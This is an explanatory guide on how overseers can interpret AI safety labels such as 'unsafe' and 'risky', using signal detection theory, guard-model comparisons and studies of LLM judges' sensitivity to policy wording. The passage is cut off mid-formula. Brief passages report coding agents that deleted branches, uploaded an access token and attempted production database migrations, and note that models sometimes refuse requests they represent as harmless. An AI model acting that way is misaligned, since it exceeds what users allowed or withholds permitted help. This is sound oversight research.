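# How to read an AI system's reports of "unsafe", "risky" or "uncertain" when its thresholds are unknown

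## What "unsafe", "risky" and "uncertain" leave out

AI systems that run on large language models attach safety words to much of what they handle. A chatbot calls a request unsafe, a coding agent calls a command risky, or a question-answering service calls its own answer uncertain. Each such statement is a report, and a report of "unsafe" or "risky" is also a flag. A report depends on how an estimate of harm or doubt compares with a cut-off, called the threshold. Developers and the people who oversee the system in use act on reports, usually without seeing the estimate or the threshold. Two systems can give opposite reports because their thresholds differ or because their estimates do, so a reader cannot tell a cautious system from a badly informed one by its words alone.

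Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. When a task needs something beyond those limits, Codex asks for approval, and a separate reviewer agent can answer instead of a human. OpenAI describes the reviewer as another Codex agent that considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact of the action. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), it grades the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Suppose the coding agent asks to delete several branches from a shared code repository, and the log shows the reviewer's rating as "high".

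A developer who reads that entry does not know whether the reviewer judged the command, its consequences, or the mismatch between the command and the user's instruction. That mismatch matters in every example Anthropic gives from its internal log of misbehaviour by its own agents: agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. Developers routinely delete branches, but this deletion went into the log because the user had not intended it.

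The developer also doesn't know what evidence the reviewer had. Vaughan writes that the reviewer judges the action against the evidence and not against the agent's internal justification, but "high" looks the same whether the reviewer had checked for a backup copy or had no way of checking. It is also unclear whether the four ordered grades measure the chance of damage, its size or some mixture. The cut-offs between grades matter because the grade affects whether a request can run. Low and medium requests can go ahead where the policy allows, a high one needs sufficient authorisation from the user, and a critical one never runs. Four grades need three cut-offs, and "high" places the case between two of them without giving the position of either.

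When a log has no flags, the reviewer may have found the actions harmless, or it may never have received them. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only eligible requests at the sandbox boundary, and it has nothing to review under the setting that never asks for approval.

### Doubt, risk and verdict

"Uncertain" is a claim about the system's own knowledge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of uncertainty as the lack or limit of an agent's knowledge. A common proxy is confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer. "Uncertain" then means that confidence fell below some level, whether or not an error would cause harm. For example, a system can be uncertain about the birth year of a minor poet, where an error hurts nobody, and quite certain about the recipe for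 a poison.

"Risky" implies possible harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the branch deletion, the severity is how much work would be lost, and the probability drops sharply if a colleague has a copy. The definition leaves open how to combine probability and severity. One reviewer might multiply them, while another might rate any threat to a production database as high risk, however unlikely, so the two could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about how risky it is.

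Calling something "unsafe" means judging that its risk exceeds a tolerable level. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they tie the tolerable level to a given context and the current values of society. That level can also depend on feasibility and cost, and the guide calls for reviewing it as technology and knowledge improve. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, applies the idea to energy storage. A storage system is in an unsafe state if conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk, and the entry adds that such risk "should be defined case by case". "Unsafe" therefore combines a factual estimate with a value judgement. An overseer who disputes the label may disagree about the odds or the damage, or may accept both estimates but be willing to tolerate more risk.

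A single report can also combine two thresholds. In "This may be unsafe", "may" has a threshold for doubt and "unsafe" has one for harm, so an agent could write the sentence when it is sure of a moderate risk or unsure about a grave one.

### Why the words need a standard from outside

The same is true when people use these words. Adjectives such as "tall", "expensive" and "risky" are gradable, meaning that a thing can be more or less so. Kennedy (1999) argues in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions* that such an adjective places a thing at some degree on a scale, and that "x is expensive" is true when that degree reaches a standard set by the context. In Kennedy's example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive compared with dog food or a used Volvo but cheap compared with other missions into outer space, though its cost was the same in both comparisons.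 Ulmer and colleagues cite a family of theories that treat likelihood words in much the same way, so that such an expression is true if the probability of the event exceeds a threshold.

Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* observes that English speakers accept "completely safe" but balk at "completely dangerous", just as they accept "fully certain" but balk at "fully uncertain". It explains this by proposing that the scale behind each pair has an endpoint on one side only. Danger, for example, can be zero but has no maximum. Read strictly, then, "safe" would mean no danger and "unsafe" would mean any danger at all, which would make the words useless for shell commands or medical treatments. But people use endpoint words loosely, and context again decides how loosely. A theatre is "empty" with a few people in it, and how few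 depends on its size and the expected attendance.

A reader without that context may well fall back on the endpoint. Kennedy argues in *Vagueness and Grammar* for a general constraint that listeners rely on conventional meaning as far as they can and use context only as a last resort. That would fit the ISO/IEC guide's complaint that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when every product carries some risk. The guide recommends replacing the word, where possible, with the objective, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". For an AI system, the equivalent would be to replace "unsafe" with something like "would delete files that have no backup".

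### Warnings, verdicts, self-predictions and refusals

Safety words can come from an assistant or agent, a judge, or a guard model, and the source of the threshold differs for each. An assistant or agent giving a warning in ordinary prose ("careful, this script is risky") can use any words, and there may be no written standard behind them. A judge is a general language model that gives a verdict on another system's output or actions under a written policy. The Codex reviewer is a judge. OpenAI keeps it separate from the working agent because optimising that agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The agent's own warnings come from a system under that pressure, which is some reason to expect its threshold for "risky" to be higher than the reviewer's, though it may not be. A guard model is similar to a judge, but its developers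 have trained it specifically to label text or actions as safe or unsafe, so part of its standard comes from the training examples.

A system can also predict its own behaviour, as in "I would ask before deleting anything" or "there is little risk that I would expose this key". An overseer can check these predictions against what the system later does, without settling what counts as harm in general, but still needs to know how small a chance the system treats as "little risk".

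Most refusals are not reports that something is unsafe, risky or uncertain. An assistant that replies "I can't help with that" has used none of these words, and the reason could be a copyright rule, a missing tool or an operator's limit on topics. Even when a refusal comes from safety training, the model may not have judged the request unsafe. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal states of three open models and found that they represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that they sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless. The models are small and old, so the details may not carry over to current systems, but the result is enough to show that "refused" and "judged unsafe" are not synonyms. A count of refusals measures the threshold for refusing and is only indirect evidence about the threshold for "unsafe".

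### Separating discrimination from threshold

One report is not enough to determine a system's threshold, although Bayesian inference can narrow the range a little. Reports on many cases with agreed answers can narrow it much further, using signal detection theory. Psychologists developed this theory to study how people decide whether they have perceived a faint signal. In the theory, an observer receives some amount of evidence on each occasion and says "yes" whenever the amount exceeds a threshold. Applying it to a system that flags unsafe cases requires two observed quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe cases that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe cases that it flags.

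Picture the evidence for "unsafe" as two bell curves of equal width on one axis, the safe cases to the left and the unsafe cases to the right. Everything to the right of the threshold gets a flag. Two numbers then describe the system:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a share and returns the point below which that share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) lies: 0 for 50 per cent, about +1 for 84 per cent, about −1 for 16 per cent. So z(H) is how far the threshold lies below the centre of the unsafe curve, in standard deviations, and z(FA) is how far it lies below the centre of the safe curve (negative when the threshold is above that centre). Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) cancels out the threshold and leaves the distance between the two centres. This distance, called d′ or discrimination, measures how well the system separates unsafe cases from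 safe ones, wherever its threshold lies. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. The lower c is, the more readily the system flags cases, so a strict system has a low c and a lenient one a high c.

Here is an invented example. Two systems each label the same 100 unsafe and 100 safe cases.

| | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
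|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 84 | 31 | +0.99 | −0.50 | 1.49 | −0.25 |
| System B | 50 | 7 | 0.00 | −1.48 | 1.48 | +0.74 |

Both systems have a d′ near 1.5, so they separate the cases about equally well, but their thresholds lie a full standard deviation apart. If they also rank the cases in the same order, then 34 of the unsafe cases and 24 of the safe ones fall between the thresholds, and A flags those 58 cases as "unsafe" while B, given the same evidence, does not. B's flags are more often right: 88 per cent of its 57, against 73 per cent of A's 115. But 35 per cent of the cases B does not flag are unsafe, against 19 per cent for A. (These percentages depend on the even mix of safe and unsafe cases. All of them would change with a different base rate, which is the share of unsafe cases among everything the system assesses.) Accuracy is 76.5 per cent for A and 71.5 per cent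 for B, which makes B look less capable when it is only more lenient. With its threshold at the midpoint, either system would flag about 77 of the unsafe cases and 23 of the safe ones.

Real models show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compare two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should. Their balanced accuracies (the average of a model's scores on examples where it should call the tool and examples where it should not) are almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely calls the tool even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. Improving them would require opposite changes, with Gemma calling the tool more often and Phi less often.

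Signal-detection writers call a positive c "conservative" because the observer gives the response sparingly. The term can mislead anyone reading these papers for safety purposes, because if the response is a flag, a "conservative" system is lenient and lets more harm through.

The two formulas also have limits. Dong and colleagues stress that c is relative to the cases in the test, because the midpoint shifts with the mix of examples. If the safe half is full of near-misses, the same system with the same threshold gets a different c. The criterion also includes any bias toward a particular answer word. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool would improve a physical situation, and also reversed the wording so that "No" meant "act". For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward answering "No". The other twelve stayed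 reluctant after the correction. If a judge answers "No" to "Is this safe?", it is therefore worth also asking "Is this unsafe?"

The equal width of the two curves is also a simplifying assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran three small open models through 168,000 trials of factual question answering and found unequal widths under all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling setting. When the widths differ, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates changes somewhat with the threshold. We would then need more than one pair of rates for each of the invented systems A and B to show that their discrimination is equal.

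### Calibration

Some systems report a number with the word or instead of it. The usual test of such numbers is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated system reports 45 per cent confidence, it is right 45 per cent of the time on average. Expected calibration error summarises a system's miscalibration as one number. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 60 per cent and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

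Suppose a second system gives the same 200 answers and attaches 70 per cent confidence to each. It gets 140 right, exactly 70 per cent, so its calibration error is zero. But its scores give no help in picking out the wrong answers, whereas the first system's scores would help somewhat. Cacioli points out that confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between right and wrong answers.

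Cacioli's measurements illustrate this less clearly than he suggests. On one set of trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral scored higher on a version of d′ that allows for unequal curves (1.97 against 1.39). Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better, though he warns that its d′ score depends heavily on how he grouped the data and that the true value is probably closer to 1.45 to 1.59. Llama-3 scores higher on the area under the curve (0.773 against 0.713), a measure of discrimination that doesn't assume bell-shaped curves and that he found stable across groupings. It therefore remains unclear which model better separates right answers from wrong ones, and this can't be determined from calibration error.

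Readers also can't infer the threshold from good calibration. A system with perfectly calibrated scores could call every answer below 0.9 "uncertain", or only those below 0.5, and human readers differ widely in the numbers they attach to such words.

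## Finding out which standard the system was given

To find out what "high risk" meant in a log, an overseer should start with the instructions behind the report, which may be in several places. Developers publish documents on how their models should behave. Whoever builds a product on a model adds a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's messages. A judge also has a policy, and a guard model has a list of harm categories. Someone inside the company can usually see most of these, while an outsider may have only the published documents.

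The meaning of "safe" varies between documents. In a document about a model's conduct, it can describe the model itself, for example its willingness to accept correction from the people who oversee it. That meaning has little to do with whether a shell command is likely to do damage, and it sets no threshold for judging the command.

Policies for judges can also define "unsafe" broadly. The policy given to the judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) lists six grounds for calling an agent's behaviour unsafe. They are helping with illegal activity, facilitating fraud, giving instructions that enable harm, sharing user data without authorisation, failing to refuse a clearly unethical request, and taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. An agent that booked the right flight without checking with the user first would be "unsafe" on the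 last ground, although nobody was likely to come to harm.

The same study offers a useful checklist for reading a policy. To decide whether two versions of a policy meant the same, its annotators compared them on six points:

- how strong the verbs are ("must", "should" or "may")
- which behaviours the policy covers
- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify an action
- which verdict applies when the facts are uncertain
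- how severe a risk must be before it counts

The last two affect the threshold most directly, and a policy can easily omit them. If a policy only bans "sharing private data", the judge has to supply both.

### What guard models count as unsafe

The first thing to look up for a guard model is its list of categories. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had five small open models answer 346 harmful questions, with and without supporting documents. Three widely used guard models then labelled the same answers.

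Meta's Llama Guard uses a hazard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. The taxonomy covers violent and non-violent crime, weapons, hate and self-harm, among other hazards. Google's ShieldGemma applies four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. It gives a probability for each, and the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if any probability exceeded 0.5. Allen AI's WildGuard checks for privacy violations, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

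| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Hate speech | 15.5 | 16.5 | 25.0 |
| Terrorism | 14.2 | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

*Percentage of answers that each guard model labelled unsafe (selected subjects).*

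The three systems' strictness differs by topic, although the bottom row makes them look about equally strict. ShieldGemma flagged a third of the answers about chemical weapons and almost none of those about fraud. None of its four policies mentions fraud, so its failure to flag a scam probably reflects what the policies cover rather than how risky the scam was. Agreement on individual answers was also only moderate for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.47 and 0.48 for those pairs and 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard.

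You can't tell from these figures which guard model was right, because the study had no agreed safe-or-unsafe answer for each response. The researchers chose the 0.5 cut-off for ShieldGemma, and a different one would change its whole column. The benchmark has no privacy questions, so it hardly tests one of WildGuard's four categories.

Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), has a partly adjustable threshold. Its categories are broad and include copyright violation, deliberate falsehoods about governments or public figures, and any sexual references featuring individuals. It labels content "Unsafe" if it is harmful in most settings, "Safe" if it is harmless in most settings, and "Controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or application. An operator can treat "Controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

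The same model, with the same knowledge, can score well or only moderately depending on whether its threshold matches that of the people who labeled the benchmark. On Aegis, whose labels follow a strict policy, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode when it classifies users' requests. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe cases flagged. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is more permissive, the model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

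Qwen's reported average of 90.0 on English requests uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. With either mode fixed throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model. An operator has to choose a mode in advance, and so would get a result closer to 86.

Qwen's "Controversial" label marks cases that fall between two thresholds Qwen selected. Qwen split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one tuned to predict "unsafe" readily and one tuned to predict "safe" readily. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and cases where the two models disagreed became "Controversial". The label therefore doesn't show whether people, cultures or companies disagree about a case.

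Qwen used this method because, in preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the model more permissive, moving borderline cases from "unsafe" to "safe". The report later contradicts this by saying that extra safe examples produced the strict model. If the mix of training examples moves the threshold, whichever the direction, a reader can't learn where the threshold lies from a guard model's category list.

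### Rewording a judge's policy

A judge should give the same verdict when its policy is reworded without changing the meaning, and should change some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" when the policy is made more lenient. Weng and colleagues tested both, using 300 agent trajectories from the ASSEBench collection and 200 from R-Judge. A trajectory is a record of everything an agent received and did during a task. The main judges were four small models of the kind companies use for this work because they are fast and cheap. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 trajectories, and the others judged subsets of 200 to 300. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 200 to check whether scale affects the results.

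A language model produced the equivalent rewrites by changing the policy's syntax (active to passive, for example), replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three people compared the versions on the six points listed earlier, and the main analysis included only rewrites for which all three agreed that no point had changed.

The strict and lenient policies cover the same six grounds. The strict one uses phrases such as "must not", "any" and "no exceptions", and requires the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and requires the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. The policies also differ in burden of proof as well as threshold. Sharing user data, for example, is unsafe under the strict policy unless the user authorised that exact recipient, whereas under the lenient policy it is unsafe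 if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or if the disclosure does significant harm.

Judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical input, even with the randomness setting at zero. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times under these conditions and counted how often two runs disagreed. They call this rate jitter and subtract it from the effect of a rewrite. Without that step, GPT-5.4-mini would look like the least stable of the judges under rewording, although most of its changes are noise.

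| Judge | Jitter | Equivalent rewrites, above jitter | "Must not" weakened to "should avoid", above jitter | Strict policy replaced by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0 |

*Percentage of verdicts that changed. A negative figure means fewer changes than identical reruns produced.*

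Replacing the strict policy with the lenient one changed 32 to 71 per cent of the four small judges' verdicts. Across these judges and GPT-5.6 Sol, 515 of the 516 changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". The wording of the threshold could therefore reverse a large share of the verdicts, and a reader who doesn't know which version was in force can't take this into account.

Equivalent rewrites had much smaller effects. For DeepSeek and Claude Haiku, the most disruptive rewrite was moving the exceptions, which changed 9.1 and 6.4 per cent of verdicts above jitter. The DeepSeek estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.2 to 14.6. The paper's summary gives 9.1 per cent as the maximum, but its detailed results show 10.4 per cent for Gemini when only the syntax changed.

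In one of DeepSeek's reversals, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health material, and human annotators had labelled the trajectory safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three runs under the original policy, and again when the policy used the passive voice. When synonyms were substituted in the policy, DeepSeek called the same trajectory unsafe on the grounds that the agent hadn't checked its right to use the text. When the exceptions were moved to the front, it also answered "unsafe", but cited a rule about private information.

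Some of the rewrites may not have been truly equivalent, even with three annotators. The paper's example of synonym substitution changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "authorization" to "consent", and the terms in each pair may differ in legal meaning. If some rewrites did change the meaning slightly, part of the effect is a reasonable response to a different policy.

Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". This seems too strong for the full switch from strict to lenient, because for every judge that switch changed at least four times as many verdicts as the average equivalent rewrite. The claim is more convincing for small edits. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changes the meaning, but it affected Claude Haiku's verdicts less than rearranging the exceptions did, and its effect on DeepSeek's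 verdicts was no larger than jitter. An overseer who softens one verb in a policy should therefore not count on the judge becoming more lenient.

### Clear cases and the larger judge

Some instability is forgivable when a case is close. ASSEBench has human labels for each trajectory under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues call a case clear when the two labels agree. On clear cases, equivalent rewrites changed 2.7 to 6.5 per cent of verdicts above jitter, excluding Gemini answers that the software could not read. Weng and colleagues also report that 18 to 43 per cent of all the changes they observed were "unreasonable", meaning that an equivalent rewrite had reversed the verdict on a clear case. That second range is a share of all changes, including those under rewrites that deliberately altered the policy, and not a share of clear cases.

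Equivalent rewrites changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than plain repetition did, which is the best result in the study. But 31 per cent of its changes still count as unreasonable, which is largely why the paper rates it "fragile" overall. That 31 per cent includes changes that would have happened without rewording, so it may reflect only random variation. It seems fairer to say that this judge handled rewording well but was noisy, and repeated runs can reveal that noise. One model isn't enough to show that larger judges in general behave this way.

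Switching from strict to lenient caused a different problem on the clear cases, where the human labels are by definition the same under both standards. The small judges changed their verdicts on 30 to 68 per cent of these cases. Claude Haiku, the steadiest in this test, changed its verdict on 47 of the 150 clear cases and on only 17 of the 50 where the human labels differed. On each of those 47, one of its two verdicts contradicts both human labels. The comparison is loose because the human annotators weren't working from exactly these two policies, but it suggests that "strict" and "lenient" shifted the judges' thresholds more than people's and changed their verdicts on partly different cases.

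Irrelevant text in the policy can also change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers, review notes and similar metadata, 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of the small judges' verdicts changed. These rates are weak evidence alone because they include jitter, which was nearly as large for some judges. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, since 35 of the 43 went from "safe" to "unsafe". An official-looking header may make a policy seem stricter.

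### Changing the system prompt

Assistants work under a system prompt and mostly answer or refuse, without giving a verdict. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether such prompts make models better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones (a higher d′) or only more willing to refuse (a lower c). They tested 13 models with 72 prompts in eight families, grouped by what the prompts prioritize, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or checking the evidence. Each family has three levels of clarity. The vague refusal prompts include "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit ones specify which requests to refuse, and the most detailed ones add instructions for uncertain cases.

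The prompts mainly moved the threshold. Average c was 0.302 under the Refuse prompts and 0.553 under the Answer prompts, and all 13 models had a lower c under Refuse. Average d′ varied only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the families. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, about the average in the study, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise its refusal rate from 73 to 81 per cent for unsafe requests and from 4 to 7 per cent for safe ones.

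Clearer prompts had a similar effect. Average c fell from 0.506 for the vague prompts to 0.435 for the explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Gupta and Tanwisuth attribute this to clarity, but the detailed prompts also mention refusal more often, which might explain part of the shift. For example, the detailed Answer prompts tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, while the vague ones don't mention refusal.

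These results measure refusals, which are an imperfect proxy for judgements that a request is unsafe. A response counted as a non-refusal if the model declined a dangerous request but offered a safer alternative, or if it asked a question. The values of c therefore probably make the models look more lenient than they were, although comparisons between prompts are less affected.

A small language model sorted the responses, and its labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105. Most of the disagreements were over safe alternatives, where only 5 of 27 labels matched. On refusals, 18 of 21 matched, which is more reassuring for this analysis.

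The evidence about current frontier models is thin. The ten open models were each tested on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, only eight of which were unsafe. The prompts still affected c more than d′ in that comparison, but eight unsafe requests are too few to show much about how any one frontier model separates safe from unsafe. The result is best supported for the ten open models, where the effect on c was also larger.

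### What to record beside a verdict

Even with the complete instructions, an overseer doesn't know the threshold, because the model still has to turn a word like "significant" into a cut-off, and models do this differently. Given the same policy and the same trajectories, pairs of the small judges in the policy study agreed on 63 to 88 per cent of verdicts.

An agreement rate depends on both a system's threshold and how well it tells cases apart. The system-prompt study measured the threshold separately, as c, and found that the choice of model affected it much more than the choice of prompt family. On a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all the variation that the other factors don't explain, the choice of model scored 0.94 and the choice of prompt family 0.29. Replacing the model while keeping the same prompt could therefore move the threshold further than rewriting the prompt would.

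The model's name isn't enough to determine this either. When Weng and colleagues repeated their tests later, the share of Claude Haiku's verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies had fallen from 32 to 24 per cent. Gemini's sensitivity to changes of syntax had fallen from the 10.4 per cent mentioned above to 2.1 per cent. They note that providers may have updated the models in the meantime.

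The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges to equivalent rewrites of the first policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of another. A team therefore can't rely on the results of a test that someone else ran with a different policy.

A report of a verdict should therefore include the full text of the policy and system prompt, keeping the headers and the order of the exceptions. It should also give the exact model version and the date, and for a guard model the categories, the mode and any numerical cut-off. Weng and colleagues propose a standard form for much of this, called a Judge Card.

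The record should include the number of runs and how the verdicts split, since "unsafe" in two runs out of three is weaker evidence than "unsafe" in all three. It should also state what the surrounding software does with an answer it can't read. Gemini returned malformed output in 153 of 735 comparisons under equivalent rewrites, and counting all of those as changed verdicts would raise its rate from 7.6 to 26.6 per cent. A pipeline that treats unreadable answers as "safe" is more lenient than its policy, and readers can't tell this from the policy text.

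## Estimating the threshold from cases with known answers

When the instructions don't specify the cut-off, an overseer can still measure it from the system's behaviour. The usual method is to run the system on a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed answers, and calculate d′ and c from its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

### Building the set and running it

The cases should resemble the system's real work. For an agent that reviews shell commands, they could be commands from its own logs, labeled by people who know what each command would have done. About half should be unsafe, even if unsafe commands are rare in practice, so that there are enough cases to estimate both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An even split doesn't distort c, because the hit rate is calculated only from unsafe cases and the false-alarm rate only from safe ones.

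Many of the cases should lie near the boundary. Suppose the set contains 100 blatantly destructive commands and 100 plainly harmless ones, and the system classifies them all correctly. The formulas then fail, because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 100 per cent. Researchers such as Dong and colleagues correct for this by adding half a flag to each count and one case to each total. The rates here become 99.5 and 0.5 per cent, which gives a c of 0. Every system that classifies all the obvious cases correctly will have the same c, however strict or lenient it is.

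People also disagree most about cases near the boundary. A written labeling policy helps, as does dropping the cases they can't agree on, but dropping too many leaves only the obvious ones again.

The system should handle each case as it would in use, with the same prompt, policy and settings, and the overseer should run the whole set more than once. When nine models answered Dong and colleagues' questions a second time with a different random seed, 93 to 100 per cent of their answers stayed the same. Repeats measure this variation, but running 100 commands three times doesn't provide 300 separate cases. Reworded copies of one command don't count as separate cases either. Dong and colleagues treat all questions that describe the same situation as one unit when they calculate uncertainty.

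The evaluator should also ask the reverse question, to remove any bias towards one answer word. If a preference for "No" raises c by b under "Is this unsafe?" and lowers it by b under "Is this safe?", the two measurements are c₀ + b and c₀ − b. Their average is c₀, the threshold without the word preference, and half their difference is b. For example, measurements of +0.9 and −0.1 give c₀ = +0.4 and b = 0.5.

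### How many cases it takes

With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error of c is about 0.10, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.2 either way. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a standard approximation for the variance of d′. Because c is half the (negative) sum of the same two z-values, its standard error is half that of d′:

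SE(c) ≈ ½ √[ H(1 − H) / (Nᵤ φ(z(H))²) + FA(1 − FA) / (Nₛ φ(z(FA))²) ]

Here Nᵤ and Nₛ are the numbers of unsafe and safe cases, and φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x. For the invented System A, which flagged 84 of 100 unsafe cases and 31 of 100 safe ones, the formula gives 0.10. For System B, which flagged 50 unsafe cases and 7 safe ones, it gives 0.11.

Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the variance of d′ exactly for different sample sizes. Halving the square roots of his figures gives these standard errors for a system with a d′ of 2 and its threshold at the midpoint:

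| Cases of each kind | Standard error of c |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.10 |
| 256 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 0.05 |

With 16 cases of each kind, a measured c of +0.3 could come from a lenient system or a moderately strict one. The error also grows as the threshold moves away from the midpoint. At a d′ of 2 and a c of +1, a system flags only about 2 per cent of safe cases. With 100 safe cases, the measured false-alarm rate therefore depends on two or three flags, and the standard error of c is about 0.15.

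Comparing two values of c takes more cases than estimating one. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts, average c differed by about 0.25 between prompts that stressed refusing and prompts that stressed answering. Two separate estimates, each from 100 cases of each kind, would differ by that much by chance fairly often, because the standard error of their difference is about 0.14. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 would require about 250 cases of each kind for each estimate.

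Miller found the usual confidence interval for d′ quite accurate from about 50 to 100 cases of each kind. Below that, estimates of d′ are also biased by an amount that depends on the sample size, so the same system can appear to discriminate differently in a small set than in a large one. Suero and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 80 cases of each kind and found that the approximation above sometimes greatly overestimated the variance. They recommend Miller's exact method, which did at least as well in every condition they tried.

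### Why c does not carry over from one benchmark to another

Suppose a system flags every case that scores above 1.5 on some scale of evidence, and it is tested on three benchmarks. The scores of safe and unsafe cases follow bell curves that all have a standard deviation of 1 but have different means.

| Benchmark | Centre of safe cases | Centre of unsafe cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
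|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 0 | 2 | 69% | 7% | +0.5 |
| Safe cases are near-misses | 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% | 0 |
| Unsafe cases are blatant | 0 | 4 | 99% | 7% | −0.5 |

The system's threshold is 1.5 in every row, but it looks lenient in the first, neutral in the second and strict in the third. Yes-or-no labels alone don't show where the centres are, so a c of +0.5 on one benchmark and −0.5 on another is no evidence that a system's threshold moved or that two systems have different thresholds.

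The answers a model can choose from can also shift c. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the tool-calling benchmark When2Call. When JEV judged whether a tool call was right, it leaned strongly toward calling (c = −1.15). When it could choose between calling, asking the user and declining, it chose "ask" for most of the examples where asking was correct, and c rose to +0.02.

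An overseer can therefore use c to compare two systems on the same reference set, or one system on the same set at two dates. Comparing across sets requires a scale with a fixed boundary and a position for every case.

### A scale with a fixed zero

FLIPACT, a test by Dong and colleagues, is an attempt at such a scale. It covers everyday physical problems rather than safety, but the judgment it tests, whether the facts warrant an action, is close to the one a reviewer makes. Each item describes a state ("The room is very dry"), gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool is a wise choice.

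A rule computes the answer. The state has a value v, with 0 as normal and up to three steps in either direction. The tool has a direction δ (+1 or −1) and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the state closer to normal:

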